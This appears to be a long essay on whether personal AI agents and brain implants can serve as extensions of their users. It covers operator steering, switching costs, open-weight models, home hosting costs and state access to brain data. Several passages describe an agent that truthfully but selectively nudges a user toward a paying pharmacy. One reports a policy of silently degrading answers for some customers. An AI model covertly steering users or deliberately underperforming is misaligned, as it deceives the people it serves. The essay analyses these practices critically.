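Hackenburg and colleagues' findings count against the merger argument. They conclude that even if both sides in a political contest have equal access to the best AI, the companies that supply it can tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Power then flows to those companies, although no user has an advantage over another. The researchers also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with rich opponents. That would depend on the supplier not taking sides.

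### Whose will the assistant extends

Friends, teachers and newspapers shape what people want, and nobody thinks that a person who takes a friend's advice has lost their will. Supporters of merger can say the same about an assistant. Influence alone is not an objection, especially if the assistant gives its user true information that they are glad to have.

An agent can carry out a person's wishes exactly after helping to change them. Suppose the woman who ordered her tablets from the cheapest pharmacy uses an agent whose operator takes payments from one pharmacy chain. Over a year, the agent often mentions, truthfully, how reliable that chain is, but it makes no such remarks about the others. She comes to prefer the chain and asks for it by name, and the agent orders from it. Her orders would match her instructions perfectly. By the plain definition of merger, the AI is an extension of her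 will, even though its operator helped shape what she wants.

If an assistant changes what its user wants, a check on obedience can't detect the change, since it compares the assistant's acts with the user's present wishes. A comparison between people would detect it. If an auditor gave differently built assistants to two randomly chosen groups and the groups came to want different things, the assistants must have caused the difference. The experiments on writing assistants used this method. Such experiments can show that an assistant has changed people's opinions on average, but not which opinions any one person would have held without it.

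An assistant's influence also differs from that of friends, who influence people in different directions, because millions of people may have the same assistant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that many people using one biased model could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

### When one group has a stake in both the model and the interface

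Steering is easier for an operator that controls several of the layers. On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was investing in Merge Labs, which is developing an ultrasound brain interface, and would work with it on AI models for science. OpenAI named six co-founders, including its own chief executive, Altman, "in a personal capacity". Merge Labs raised $252 million according to Bloomberg, or $250 million according to TechCrunch, and the other investors reportedly included Bain Capital and the technology entrepreneur Gabe Newell. These details come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), which also says the company began as a project inside Forest Neurotech, a non-profit research group.

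The size of OpenAI's stake in Merge Labs is unknown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Altman, who heads OpenAI, would not invest his own money, though founders often hold shares without buying them. He helped to found Merge Labs, which may one day supply the link between people's brains and OpenAI's models.

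OpenAI expects brain interfaces to depend on what it calls AI operating systems, which would interpret a person's intent and adapt to each individual. The company that supplied such a system would sit between the person's brain and everything else, and could send each request to its own model first. A rival's model might remain available but be slower or harder to reach. The device is still in early research, and OpenAI has not announced any plan to make it work only with its own models.

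Staff at Merge Labs have also written that they want to "transmit and receive information" with ultrasound. That might mean sending information into the brain as well as reading from it, which would give the device's operator a more direct kind of influence than words. The phrase might also refer only to imaging, which works by sending out sound and receiving the echo.

Musk is in a similar position. He runs Neuralink, whose engineers gave a man who had lost his speech a way to command Grok, an AI from another of Musk's companies. There is a good case for joining the two, since engineers can adjust the decoder and the model to each other, and a patient has one company to call when something breaks. But if the man had disliked Grok, the same group of companies would have decided whether he could use a different AI.

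### Why people would stay with an operator they dislike

A switching cost is the money, time or trouble it takes a customer to move to a rival. Economists call it lock-in when switching costs keep customers with a supplier they would otherwise leave.

Suppose that switching services would cost a user S pounds, and that the user expects to need the service for T more months. Ignoring interest, the user is better off staying as long as the operator overcharges by less than S ÷ T a month. With a personal agent, the main cost of switching is the time spent teaching a new agent what the old one knew. If that takes 20 hours and the user values an hour at £15, S is £300, so over two years the operator could overcharge by up to £12.50 a month. With an implant, switching requires another operation. If that costs £30,000 and the user expects to need the implant for ten years, the limit rises to £250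 a month, even without counting the risks of brain surgery. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real, and the Leggetts' offer of a second mortgage shows how much some users would pay to keep an implant.

Instead of taking its margin as a higher price, an operator could show advertisements, use the person's data or favour a business partner, and the user would tolerate any of these up to the same limit. Hidden steering also appeals to the operator because it is harder to notice than a price rise. In the social media experiment, most people missed a slant that the researchers had deliberately made strong.

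European data protection law gives people the right to take the data they have supplied to one company and move it to another. But European regulators have interpreted this right as excluding what the company has inferred about them, and an agent's knowledge of its user's tastes is largely inferred. With implants, even ownership is unsettled. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep property rights in a device, and in the AI that runs it, once they have become part of someone's body.

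### Competition and common standards

In defense of premise 3, people can leave a company that treats them badly, and companies know it. This pressure works fairly well for agents. OpenAI reversed its flattering update within days, and a company with no rivals might have taken longer. But competition corrects only the problems customers notice, and it can also reward the wrong thing. Early users liked the flattering GPT-4o, so a company competing only for their approval would have kept it.

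Competition among implant makers may keep prices down for people who have not yet had surgery. It does much less for someone who already has an implant, unless another company can take over its care.

Common standards could let people with brain implants use AI from different companies. In May 2025 Apple announced a protocol that lets brain interfaces control its phones, tablets and headsets through Switch Control, a feature for people who can't use a touchscreen. Synchron, an implant company, was the first to adopt it. A person whose implant works with the protocol can use ordinary apps, including AI apps, without the implant maker having to build a connection to each.

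Apple's protocol covers only the step between the decoder and the phone. It does not let another company's decoder read the electrodes or let users move an agent's memory to a rival agent. Because Apple wrote the protocol, users also depend on Apple. A stronger standard would require makers to publish how to read their devices' signals, so that others could maintain the software if the maker went bankrupt. That would have helped Argus II users with software faults, but not with broken parts. Criminals could also study the published details, and a security flaw in a brain implant is more worrying than one in a keyboard.

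### Duties of support and of loyalty

Governments could require a company to keep supporting its implants. Anders Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, compares the Argus II to other "smart" products that stop working when their makers lose interest. But he also notes, in a passage that BioEdge quotes, that a company that goes bust can't fulfil a duty of support. He wants patients to give informed consent to the economic and technical arrangements as well as the surgery, including how much control they will have over the device. But Leggett would probably have accepted almost any terms in 2010, and a warning would not have kept her device running.

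A duty to provide support would survive bankruptcy if the company had to fund it in advance through a trust or insurance. If support cost £5,000 a year for each patient and had to last 20 years, a maker with 350 patients would need about £35 million, or £100,000 each, before interest. That may be reasonable for a device that restores a sense, but the requirement would make it harder for small companies to start. NeuroVista might never have found the money to begin the trial that helped Leggett. Public insurance for trial participants could reduce this problem by spreading the cost.

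Support duties would keep a device working, but they would not stop its operator from using it against the user. To prevent this, some lawyers have proposed a duty of loyalty like that of a trustee or solicitor. A company under such a duty would have to put its user's interests ahead of its own, so it could not take a pharmacy's money to recommend that pharmacy. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued for similar duties on companies that hold sensitive information about people. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. A statute could put the user first, but the user's interest would still have to be defined. Many people enjoyed being flattered by an AI assistant in April 2025, and a court would have to decide whether a loyal assistant should have flattered them.

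A duty of loyalty also works only if someone can tell when a company has broken it. A slant in a model's answers might leave no trail, whereas a pharmacy's payments would show up in the accounts. An auditor could look for a slant by running the kind of experiment that Jakesch and colleagues ran. As a rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect requires about 16 ÷ d² people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers. The writing assistants had effects of about 0.2, which calls for 400 people in each group. A slant a tenth as strong would call for 40,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users can routinely run a test of that size, but few universities or regulators can, so the smallest biases would be visible mainly to the company responsible for them.

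Regulators could narrow that gap by requiring companies to record every change to a model's instructions and training, and to give auditors access to the model itself. Some users could avoid part of the problem by running an openly published model on their own computers, where no company could change it, though its maker would still have shaped its views.

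## Whether people can run the AI themselves

The surest way to stop a company from changing or shutting down a personal AI is to run it on a computer the company doesn't control, which requires a model with open weights. Running the model at home would remove the operator from two of the six layers between a person and an AI, the model and the cloud. The agent's record of its user could stay at home too. Someone with an implant would still depend on its maker for the device, firmware and decoder, and shops and banks could still refuse to deal with an agent run from home.

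### What a downloaded copy gives its owner

A company can't take back an AI model that somebody has already downloaded. In March 2025 the French developer Mistral retired its model Mistral Large 2, and it now points developers to a newer one. People who used the old model through Mistral's own service had to switch, but anyone with a copy can still run it. The model's entry in the company's documentation, Mistral (2024), still lists the weights.

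A copy that people run themselves also stays the same until they change it, so a company can't alter it with an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. A researcher looking for bias can ask it thousands of variations of the same question, knowing that nobody has altered the model in between. Reading the parameters is much less useful, since nobody can yet predict from billions of numbers what a model will recommend. Owners can change the model's behaviour by training it further on their own examples, but criminals can also modify it to remove its refusals.

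The owner usually can't find out where a model's slant came from, because developers rarely publish their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3*, for example, lists published weights but no information on the data behind them. But Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released everything, including the data and the training code.

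Owners also depend on developers for improvements. A model that is three months behind the best when someone installs it will be 15 months behind a year later, unless a developer publishes a replacement.

### How far behind open models are

Analysts measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the first closed model that reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 with an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

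In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. Its later findings on particular skills, listed in *Open-weight models*, show longer gaps.

| Source | What the test measures | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
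| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | 3 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on one popular index, and it reached zero on the date in his title. He didn't trust the result, because the average gap over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka published his figure of 93 days on that same date, using a different index.

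### Why a few months can matter

A gap in months measures how long ago closed models passed a given level, not how far ahead they are now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by June Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so an open model can match the best score from a few months ago just after a new closed model has far surpassed it. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to an average difference of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

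Small differences in accuracy also add up over a long job. Suppose one model gets 99% of its steps right and another 98%, and a single mistake spoils the result. They would succeed 90% and 82% of the time on a 10-step task, but 37% and 13% of the time on a 100-step task. A personal agent that works alone for hours is doing the longer kind of task. Mozilla calculates that their 4.4-month lead lets closed models complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task half the time, an open one could do a task of about 7 hours half the time.

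Published scores may also overstate some models' abilities, because developers can train on questions that resemble the test. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the index that Dborin used, rebuilt it in late 2026 so that laboratories could not train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that any single figure for the gap hides which abilities the open models lack.

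There is a good case that open models are already good enough for many uses. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that hardly anyone did valuable work with the open models of early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. Someone who wants an agent to sort mail and book flights does not need the best model. But merger was meant to protect people in disputes where the other side has a better model, such as when a tenant contests a bill from a landlord whose agent can work through twice as much paperwork without a mistake.

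### Fitting a large model into a home computer

Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. It promotes the model as a way for people and institutions to "own, customize, and control their AI". Whether one person can do that depends mostly on how much memory their computer has.

Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Rounding each one to 4 bits, or half a byte, shrinks the model to 525 gigabytes with some loss of quality. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, Mistral recommends 75 gigabytes at 4 bits, 22% more than the parameters alone occupy. The same allowance would bring Large 4 to about 640 gigabytes. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, the compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's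 B200 or B300 data-centre chips. Four B200s have 768 gigabytes of memory in total.

For each token (a word or a piece of one), Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters. The parameters sit in groups called experts, and a component called the router picks a few groups for each token. This cuts the arithmetic to about a twentieth. As the chip-rental company Spheron explains, it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. Mistral's *Model weights* shows this with two older models. Mixtral 8x22B uses 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters at a time and needs 300 gigabytes of memory, while Mistral Large 2 uses all of its 123 billion and needs 250.

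Keeping the idle experts on disk would save memory but make the model very slow. At 4 bits each, 52 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes. Apple's Mac Studio, a powerful desktop computer, reads 11 gigabytes a second from its disk, according to Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*. If it had to read all 26 gigabytes from disk for every token, each token would take 2.4 seconds and a 500-token answer about 20 minutes.

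Apple (2026) offers the Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Large 4's parameters would fill nearly all of that, leaving no useful room for the operating system or the user's text. Rounding them to 3 bits would shrink the model to 394 gigabytes, which fits, but the answers would get worse. The price has also risen. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) gives a minimum of $22,299, whereas a 2025 model with the same memory cost $9,499. A worldwide memory shortage explains most of the increase, so prices may fall again.

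The other way to get enough memory is to rent it. Thunder Compute has advertised a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together have 640 gigabytes of memory, for $23.12 an hour. The table compares this server with machines people can buy. It uses the allowance from Mistral's figures and ignores the memory the operating system needs.

| Machine | Memory (GB) | Price | Largest model at 4 bits (billions of parameters) |
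|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good laptop | 32 | Varies | 50 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 | $5,899 | 210 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 | $11,299 | 420 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 | $22,299 | 840 |
| Rented server, eight H100s | 640 | $23.12 an hour | 1,050 |

A laptop can still run a useful model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, level with Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship in August 2025. Epoch AI tested the version that Alibaba hosts, which may differ slightly from the downloadable one. The result fits Epoch AI's 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics chip match the frontier within a year. But the best closed model in February 2026 scored 156.6, so a laptop owner was much further behind than the usual estimates of the gap suggest. Those estimates compare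 the best closed models with the best open ones, which don't fit on a laptop.

### What independence costs

The rented server would cost about $16,600 a month if it ran all the time. Even the Mac is a poor way to save money. According to Thunder Compute, Mistral charges $0.50 per million tokens that Mistral Large 3 reads and $1.50 per million that it writes. An agent that read ten million tokens a day and wrote one million would cost $6.50 a day, so the price of the 512-gigabyte Mac would pay for more than nine years of service. A company can charge so little because its chips serve other customers when one customer isn't using them. Spheron and Thunder Compute both make money from people who run their own models, yet both concede that buying the service from the developer is usually cheaper. Spheron recommends running a model yourself to control your data, not to save money.

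If a thousand people rented the server together, each would pay about $17 a month, and 125 would share each chip, compared with roughly 1,150 ChatGPT users per chip at the end of 2025. The server would slow down when everyone's agents worked at once, and somebody would have to maintain it. The owner of the data centre could end the contract, but the group could then move its model and its members' records to another data centre. Nobody can do that with an account at a company that keeps its model closed. I think this is the most realistic form of user control, although each member would depend on the group.

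### Who releases the models

People can run strong AI themselves only if somebody keeps publishing strong models, and only a few organisations can afford to train them. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported that Chinese laboratories led the field for most of 2026, and that new American models came from Nvidia and a company called Reflection that autumn. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was still about three months ahead of the best American one in December. On his blog, Windows on Theory, Barak lists America's weakness in open weights among the trends that don't bode well for a decentralised future. Users outside both countries often have to choose between a closed American model and an open Chinese one.

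Developers can also change their minds about publishing weights. Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights through its Llama models, the largest of which was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out. In April 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI's data list as available only through Meta's service. Meta seems to have published some version after all, since Mistral's comparisons from October include a "Muse Spark Open". Mistral reports that this version scored 6% on a coding test, against 41% for Mistral Large 4. Alibaba has published many models in its Qwen series but kept Qwen 3.6 Plus on its own servers. OpenAI went the other way in August 2025 and published gpt-oss-120b, though the model scored about 9 points below GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI released two days later.

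A developer usually has a commercial reason to publish its models, such as winning customers from a stronger rival, and may lose that reason once it takes the lead. Governments can also intervene. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not erase the copies people already have, but without new releases those copies would soon be out of date.

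### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants to reduce this dependence. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but he objects to the usual remedy of letting a few companies decide who may work with the best models. His example is an Anthropic policy that let the company silently worsen its AI's answers when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski criticizes the company for assuming the decision was its to make. Premise 3 fails for the same reason whenever an operator can make such a decision, even if it later reverses it.

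He proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public bodies would share researchers, computers and models and work in the open. He also thinks this would be safer, since more people could find mistakes. His model is the internet, which stayed open because engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without permission.

The comparison is weakest on money. Anyone could adopt an internet protocol almost for free once it was published. Training one new frontier model costs billions of dollars, by Konwinski's account, and a commons would have to do it again every few months to keep up. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. If it raised $5 billion a year, a hypothetical and very optimistic figure, that would be less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together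 expect to spend on capital investment in 2026.

Konwinski hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards new designs that the big laboratories have overlooked. This does happen, but the laboratories can also use any published design, and they have far more chips. A commons might do better to aim for a model that is good enough for most people's agents and small enough to run on machines they can afford, and to publish the data as the Swiss consortium did. Konwinski lists public investment, philanthropy and companies as sources of funding, but names no sum or funder. If governments paid for most of it, as they do for public computers, they would probably want some say in what the model may do.

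## What governments could do with widespread brain interfaces

A government can do more to a personal AI than the company that runs it can. It can order every operator in the country to hand over records, change their software or drop a customer. It can also forbid operators to tell anyone about these orders and prosecute those who refuse to comply. If premise 3 is true, a person's merged AI has to be safe from routine court orders as well as from dictators.

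### A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow

Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, describes the worst case, in which a dictator uses interfaces to read people's feelings about the government. Dictators can already watch what people do, he argues, but can't see what they think, so careful opponents stay hidden, sometimes inside the ruling party. An interface would expose them before they had spoken to anyone. He expects companies to record a lot of brain data to improve their products, and governments to demand it.

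Rafferty thinks devices that stimulate the brain are even more dangerous. Doctors already use stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease and some severe depression, and researchers have used it to provoke fear and pain. A state that could do this precisely might hurt people whenever they considered resisting, or stop them from feeling anger at the government. The police could implant a captured dissident, who would then willingly lead them to other dissidents. Crackdowns sometimes set off riots that bring down a regime, but a population with these implants would not riot.

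Nuclear weapons would protect such a regime from invasion. Democracies would still collapse now and then, but no dictatorship would turn back into a democracy, so Rafferty expects that every country would eventually become a dictatorship. To illustrate with invented rates, if each free country had a 0.5% chance a year of becoming a dictatorship, and each dictatorship a 1% chance of becoming free, two thirds of countries would be free in the long run. If dictatorships never fell, 61% of today's free countries would still be free after 100 years, and only 8% after 500.

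This reasoning assumes that free countries would gain nothing from the same technology. Reliable lie detection might help them last longer too, by letting a democracy check that its generals intend to obey the constitution or letting rival states verify a treaty. But whoever ran the lie detector could abuse it.

### Rafferty's estimates

In a 2020 draft, Rafferty estimated the risk over the next hundred years by multiplying five probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. The published paper gives no probabilities.

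| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced interfaces come into mass use | 70% | 85% |
| Some government uses them to control much of its population | 30% | 70% |
| Such regimes spread across the world | 5% | 10% |
| They control practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| They last until humanity ends | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

Rafferty compared the results with a guess by the economist Bryan Caplan, who put the chance of a lasting world dictatorship at 5% over a thousand years, or about 0.5% a century. Rafferty's cautious figure is 1.7 times that, and he was only moderately confident that his numbers were right to within a factor of ten.

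The 70% rests partly on a 2011 survey in which 86% of BCI researchers expected interfaces for healthy people to be on sale within ten years. They were right in a narrow sense, since anyone can buy a headset that records brain waves, but these headsets cannot do what the argument requires. Rafferty also assumed that advanced interfaces would be easier to build than human-level AI, and AI has since advanced much faster than implants. For the 30%, he cited the obvious attraction for dictators and a count of 91 undemocratic countries in 2019. He kept the third figure low because nuclear weapons make conquest unlikely and a century is a short time for every major power to fall.

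The result depends heavily on these judgements. Lowering the first figure to 20% and the second to 10%, which is just as defensible, cuts the total to 0.08%. The draft is more useful for showing which steps matter than for its final percentage.

### What the devices can do now

Readers of the draft objected that the argument depends on a device that is cheap enough for most of a population and can both read and stimulate the brain precisely. Such a device would probably have to be an implant. Many people already have implants that stimulate the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions, but only around a hundred have one that turns brain activity into commands for a computer.

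Wearable devices are much cruder. They use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the skin. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who studies neurotechnology, said in WBUR's *'Battle for your brain'* (2023) that EEG earbuds can be very accurate about basic states such as attention, boredom and stress. The earbuds can't decode a person's inner monologue.

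In 2023, a University of Texas team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. Each volunteer first spent about 16 hours in a room-sized scanner, and a decoder trained on one person worked poorly on another. Volunteers could also defeat the decoder by silently telling themselves a different story.

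Stimulation must also be fitted to the individual. Luisa Rodriguez's interview *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals* describes a woman whose severe depression had resisted every other treatment. Doctors implanted electrodes, found the pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms, and set the device to interrupt it whenever it appeared. She recovered a normal range of emotions. The case makes Rafferty's fear more plausible, but the patient wanted the treatment and helped her doctors find the pattern.

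Even a good thought detector would make too many mistakes to find dissidents reliably. In a country of 10 million adults where one in a thousand is planning resistance, a test that is right 95% of the time would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in fifty of the people flagged would be plotters. A government that cared about justice couldn't use such a test, but a dictator might find it useful, because people who believe a machine can read their thoughts may censor themselves.

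Police have already used cruder brain tests. Farahany told Rodriguez that officers in the United Arab Emirates have put EEG headsets on suspects and looked for signs that they recognised details of a crime. Prosecutors there have apparently won murder convictions this way. Indian police have used similar technology for years.

### Compelling the operator

If people buy brain interfaces themselves, a government can get their brain data without implanting anyone, by sending the operator a legal demand. Police already obtain records from the makers of fitness trackers to check suspects' alibis, and Farahany expects them to do the same with brain data. She had also heard, but could not confirm, that a defendant with epilepsy asked an implant company for his own recordings, hoping to prove he was having a seizure during an alleged assault. A prosecutor could request such data too.

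The UN Secretary-General has given the same warning about consumer devices. According to Eurasia Review's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?*, his October 2026 report cautions that governments could obtain data from headsets sold for gaming or wellness, and that the data could be used as evidence in court.

Personal agents make the problem more immediate. The police would learn far more from an agent's record of its user's plans, messages and purchases than from a year of EEG earbud readings, and millions of people are already creating such records.

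Engineers could protect users by designing implants that decode signals on the user's own phone and encrypt anything stored elsewhere, so that the operator has nothing to hand over. This works well against a demand for old records, but less well against an order to change the next software update. Governments also resist such designs. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users, after newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered the company to give it access.

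A government can also have people cut off from services they depend on. In February 2022 Canada invoked emergency powers against protesters blockading Ottawa with lorries. The police gave banks the names of people involved, and the banks froze more than 200 accounts without a court order. The freeze ended within weeks, but a federal judge took until January 2024 to rule that the government had acted unlawfully. Canada is a democracy with independent courts, and its government did this by contacting a few institutions that almost everyone depends on. Losing an AI that worked as part of oneself could be worse than losing a bank account for a few weeks, particularly for someone who speaks through it.

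The number of operators matters because a government has to spend effort on each order, and each operator might refuse. If 50 million people got their agents from three companies, a government would need three orders. If they belonged to cooperatives of a thousand members that each rented a server, it would need 50,000, and some would probably leak or end up in court. This advantage shrinks if the cooperatives all rent from the same few data centres. People who run a model at home are the hardest to reach, since the police have to seize their computers one at a time.

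*Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, takes a similar view of where control lies. It argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim, because devices, models, cloud services and business practices together determine what happens to people. It also acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed.

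### China's industrial policy

China's government has published detailed plans for brain interfaces, mainly aimed at building an industry. In the summer of 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other departments issued a policy for the sector. It calls for breakthroughs in key technologies by 2027 and for two or three companies with global influence by 2030. Besides medical implants, it promotes mass production of wearable devices. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan also list brain interfaces among the industries that should drive future growth. Regulators' March 2026 approval of NEO for sale fits this programme.

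One proposed use is to warn workers in dangerous industries such as mining, nuclear power and electricity supply when they are about to faint. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), a Chinese power company has reportedly sent workers home or taken them off critical posts when sensors in their hats gave a warning. Lorry drivers and miners elsewhere wear headbands for the same purpose. Tired workers on high-voltage lines are a real hazard, and monitoring them doesn't imply a plan to police opinion. But it does make it normal for workers to give an employer readings from their brains, and in a state-owned company the employer is part of the state.

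China has also issued ethical guidelines that ask brain interface researchers to obtain informed consent and protect privacy. Its data protection law covers state bodies, but lets them process data without telling the person if notice would hinder their work. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. The government therefore has the legal means to obtain brain data from a Chinese operator, whatever its reasons for promoting the industry.

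Farahany told WBUR that China has described the human brain as a sixth domain of warfare. Her remark is about military thinking and the 2025 policy is an industrial plan, so neither is good evidence about the other. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also funds work on brain interfaces.

### Which laws bind the state

Most of the new laws on brain data restrict companies. The table shows which of them also restrict governments.

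| Measure | Status | Binds companies | Binds the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado's neural data law | In force since August 2024 | Yes | Largely exempt |
| California's neural data law | In force since January 2025 | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | In force since February 2025 | Yes | Yes, except for the military and national security |
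| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted November 2025 | No | Asks states to act, but is not binding |
| US MIND Act | A bill | No | Would lead to guidance for federal agencies |

Chile's constitution now requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued because the company kept his brain data on its servers. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The court held that a company needs specific consent to use such data for research, even without the person's name attached. Five months earlier, Emotiv's chief executive, Tan Le, had told WBUR that the company didn't sell or share anyone's data without explicit consent. The constitution also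 binds the police and ministries, but the Emotiv case did not test how strictly the courts would enforce the protection against them.

Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive categories in their consumer privacy laws. *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) reports that no California legislator voted against the change. But both states' laws regulate businesses and let them comply with subpoenas. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) adds that California's extra protection applies only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics about someone. The laws may still help indirectly, because the police can't subpoena a recording that the user has made the company delete.

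Later state measures are similar. Most of Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026. It covers only the central nervous system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, so it excludes a wristband that reads nerves in the arm. The 2026 bills that Cooley (2026) reviewed would cover insurers, employers, data brokers and companies that sell neurotechnology.

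Americans' main protection from their own government is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches. In 2018 the Supreme Court applied it to location records held by phone companies, ruling that police generally need a warrant to get them. Brain data seems at least as private, but the Court has not ruled on it.

Federal legislation has made little progress. Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would make the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, study the gaps in existing law. It would also require guidance on how federal agencies may collect neural data, according to CSIS's *When Thought Becomes Data*. That guidance would be the only part of the bill aimed at the government. Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law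 in November 2026.

The European Union has no special category for neural data, but its AI Act bans AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, and AI that infers emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply to public authorities as well as companies. However, police may still use AI to infer emotions under stricter rules, and the Act's national security exemption covers the agencies that would be most interested in dissent.

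UNESCO's recommendation is broader and weaker. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) explains that it sets an international benchmark, which each country must put into its own law. India has no separate legal category for neural data, but it has one of the clearest limits on the police. In 2010 its Supreme Court ruled that investigators may not force anyone to take a lie-detector or brain-based test, because the constitution protects people from self-incrimination.

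A constitutional right helps only where judges can enforce it against the government. For people in other countries, Rafferty suggests technical defences, such as cyberattacks on the system or an electromagnetic pulse that would disable every implant in an area. The pulse would free people the state was controlling, but it would also silence anyone who needed an implant to speak.

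## Whether early access becomes a lasting lead

Even if governments left brain interfaces and personal agents alone, some people would get them years before others. The fourth premise is that these early users do not keep a decisive lead.

Several things can make a lead grow. Early users can reinvest their gains, for instance by spending the money an AI earns them on more AI. They also learn by using AI, so they get more out of the next version than a beginner does. A laboratory can use its AI to build a better AI. Some advantages go only to whoever is first, such as a patent or the only site in a region with enough electricity for a data centre.

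Other forces close the gap between early and later users. Prices fall, so later users pay less for the same capability, and copying a discovery is usually easier than making it. On many tasks, a better AI also adds nothing once the job is done well. If two agents both book the right flight, the more capable one gives its user no advantage.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose people with a merged AI increase what they can do 50 percentage points a year faster than people without one. If growth compounds continuously, a head start of t years puts them ahead by a factor of e^(0.5t). That factor is about 1.18 for a four-month head start and about 12 for a five-year one.

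Open models trail closed ones by roughly four months, but the first healthy people with implants might have a head start closer to five years, since surgeons can't operate on everyone at once. Once later users get the same AI and grow at the same rate, the early users' lead lasts forever but stays at the same ratio. A four-month head start would then leave a 1.18-fold lead, which is smaller than many differences between colleagues, while a five-year head start would leave a twelvefold lead, which could be very dangerous.

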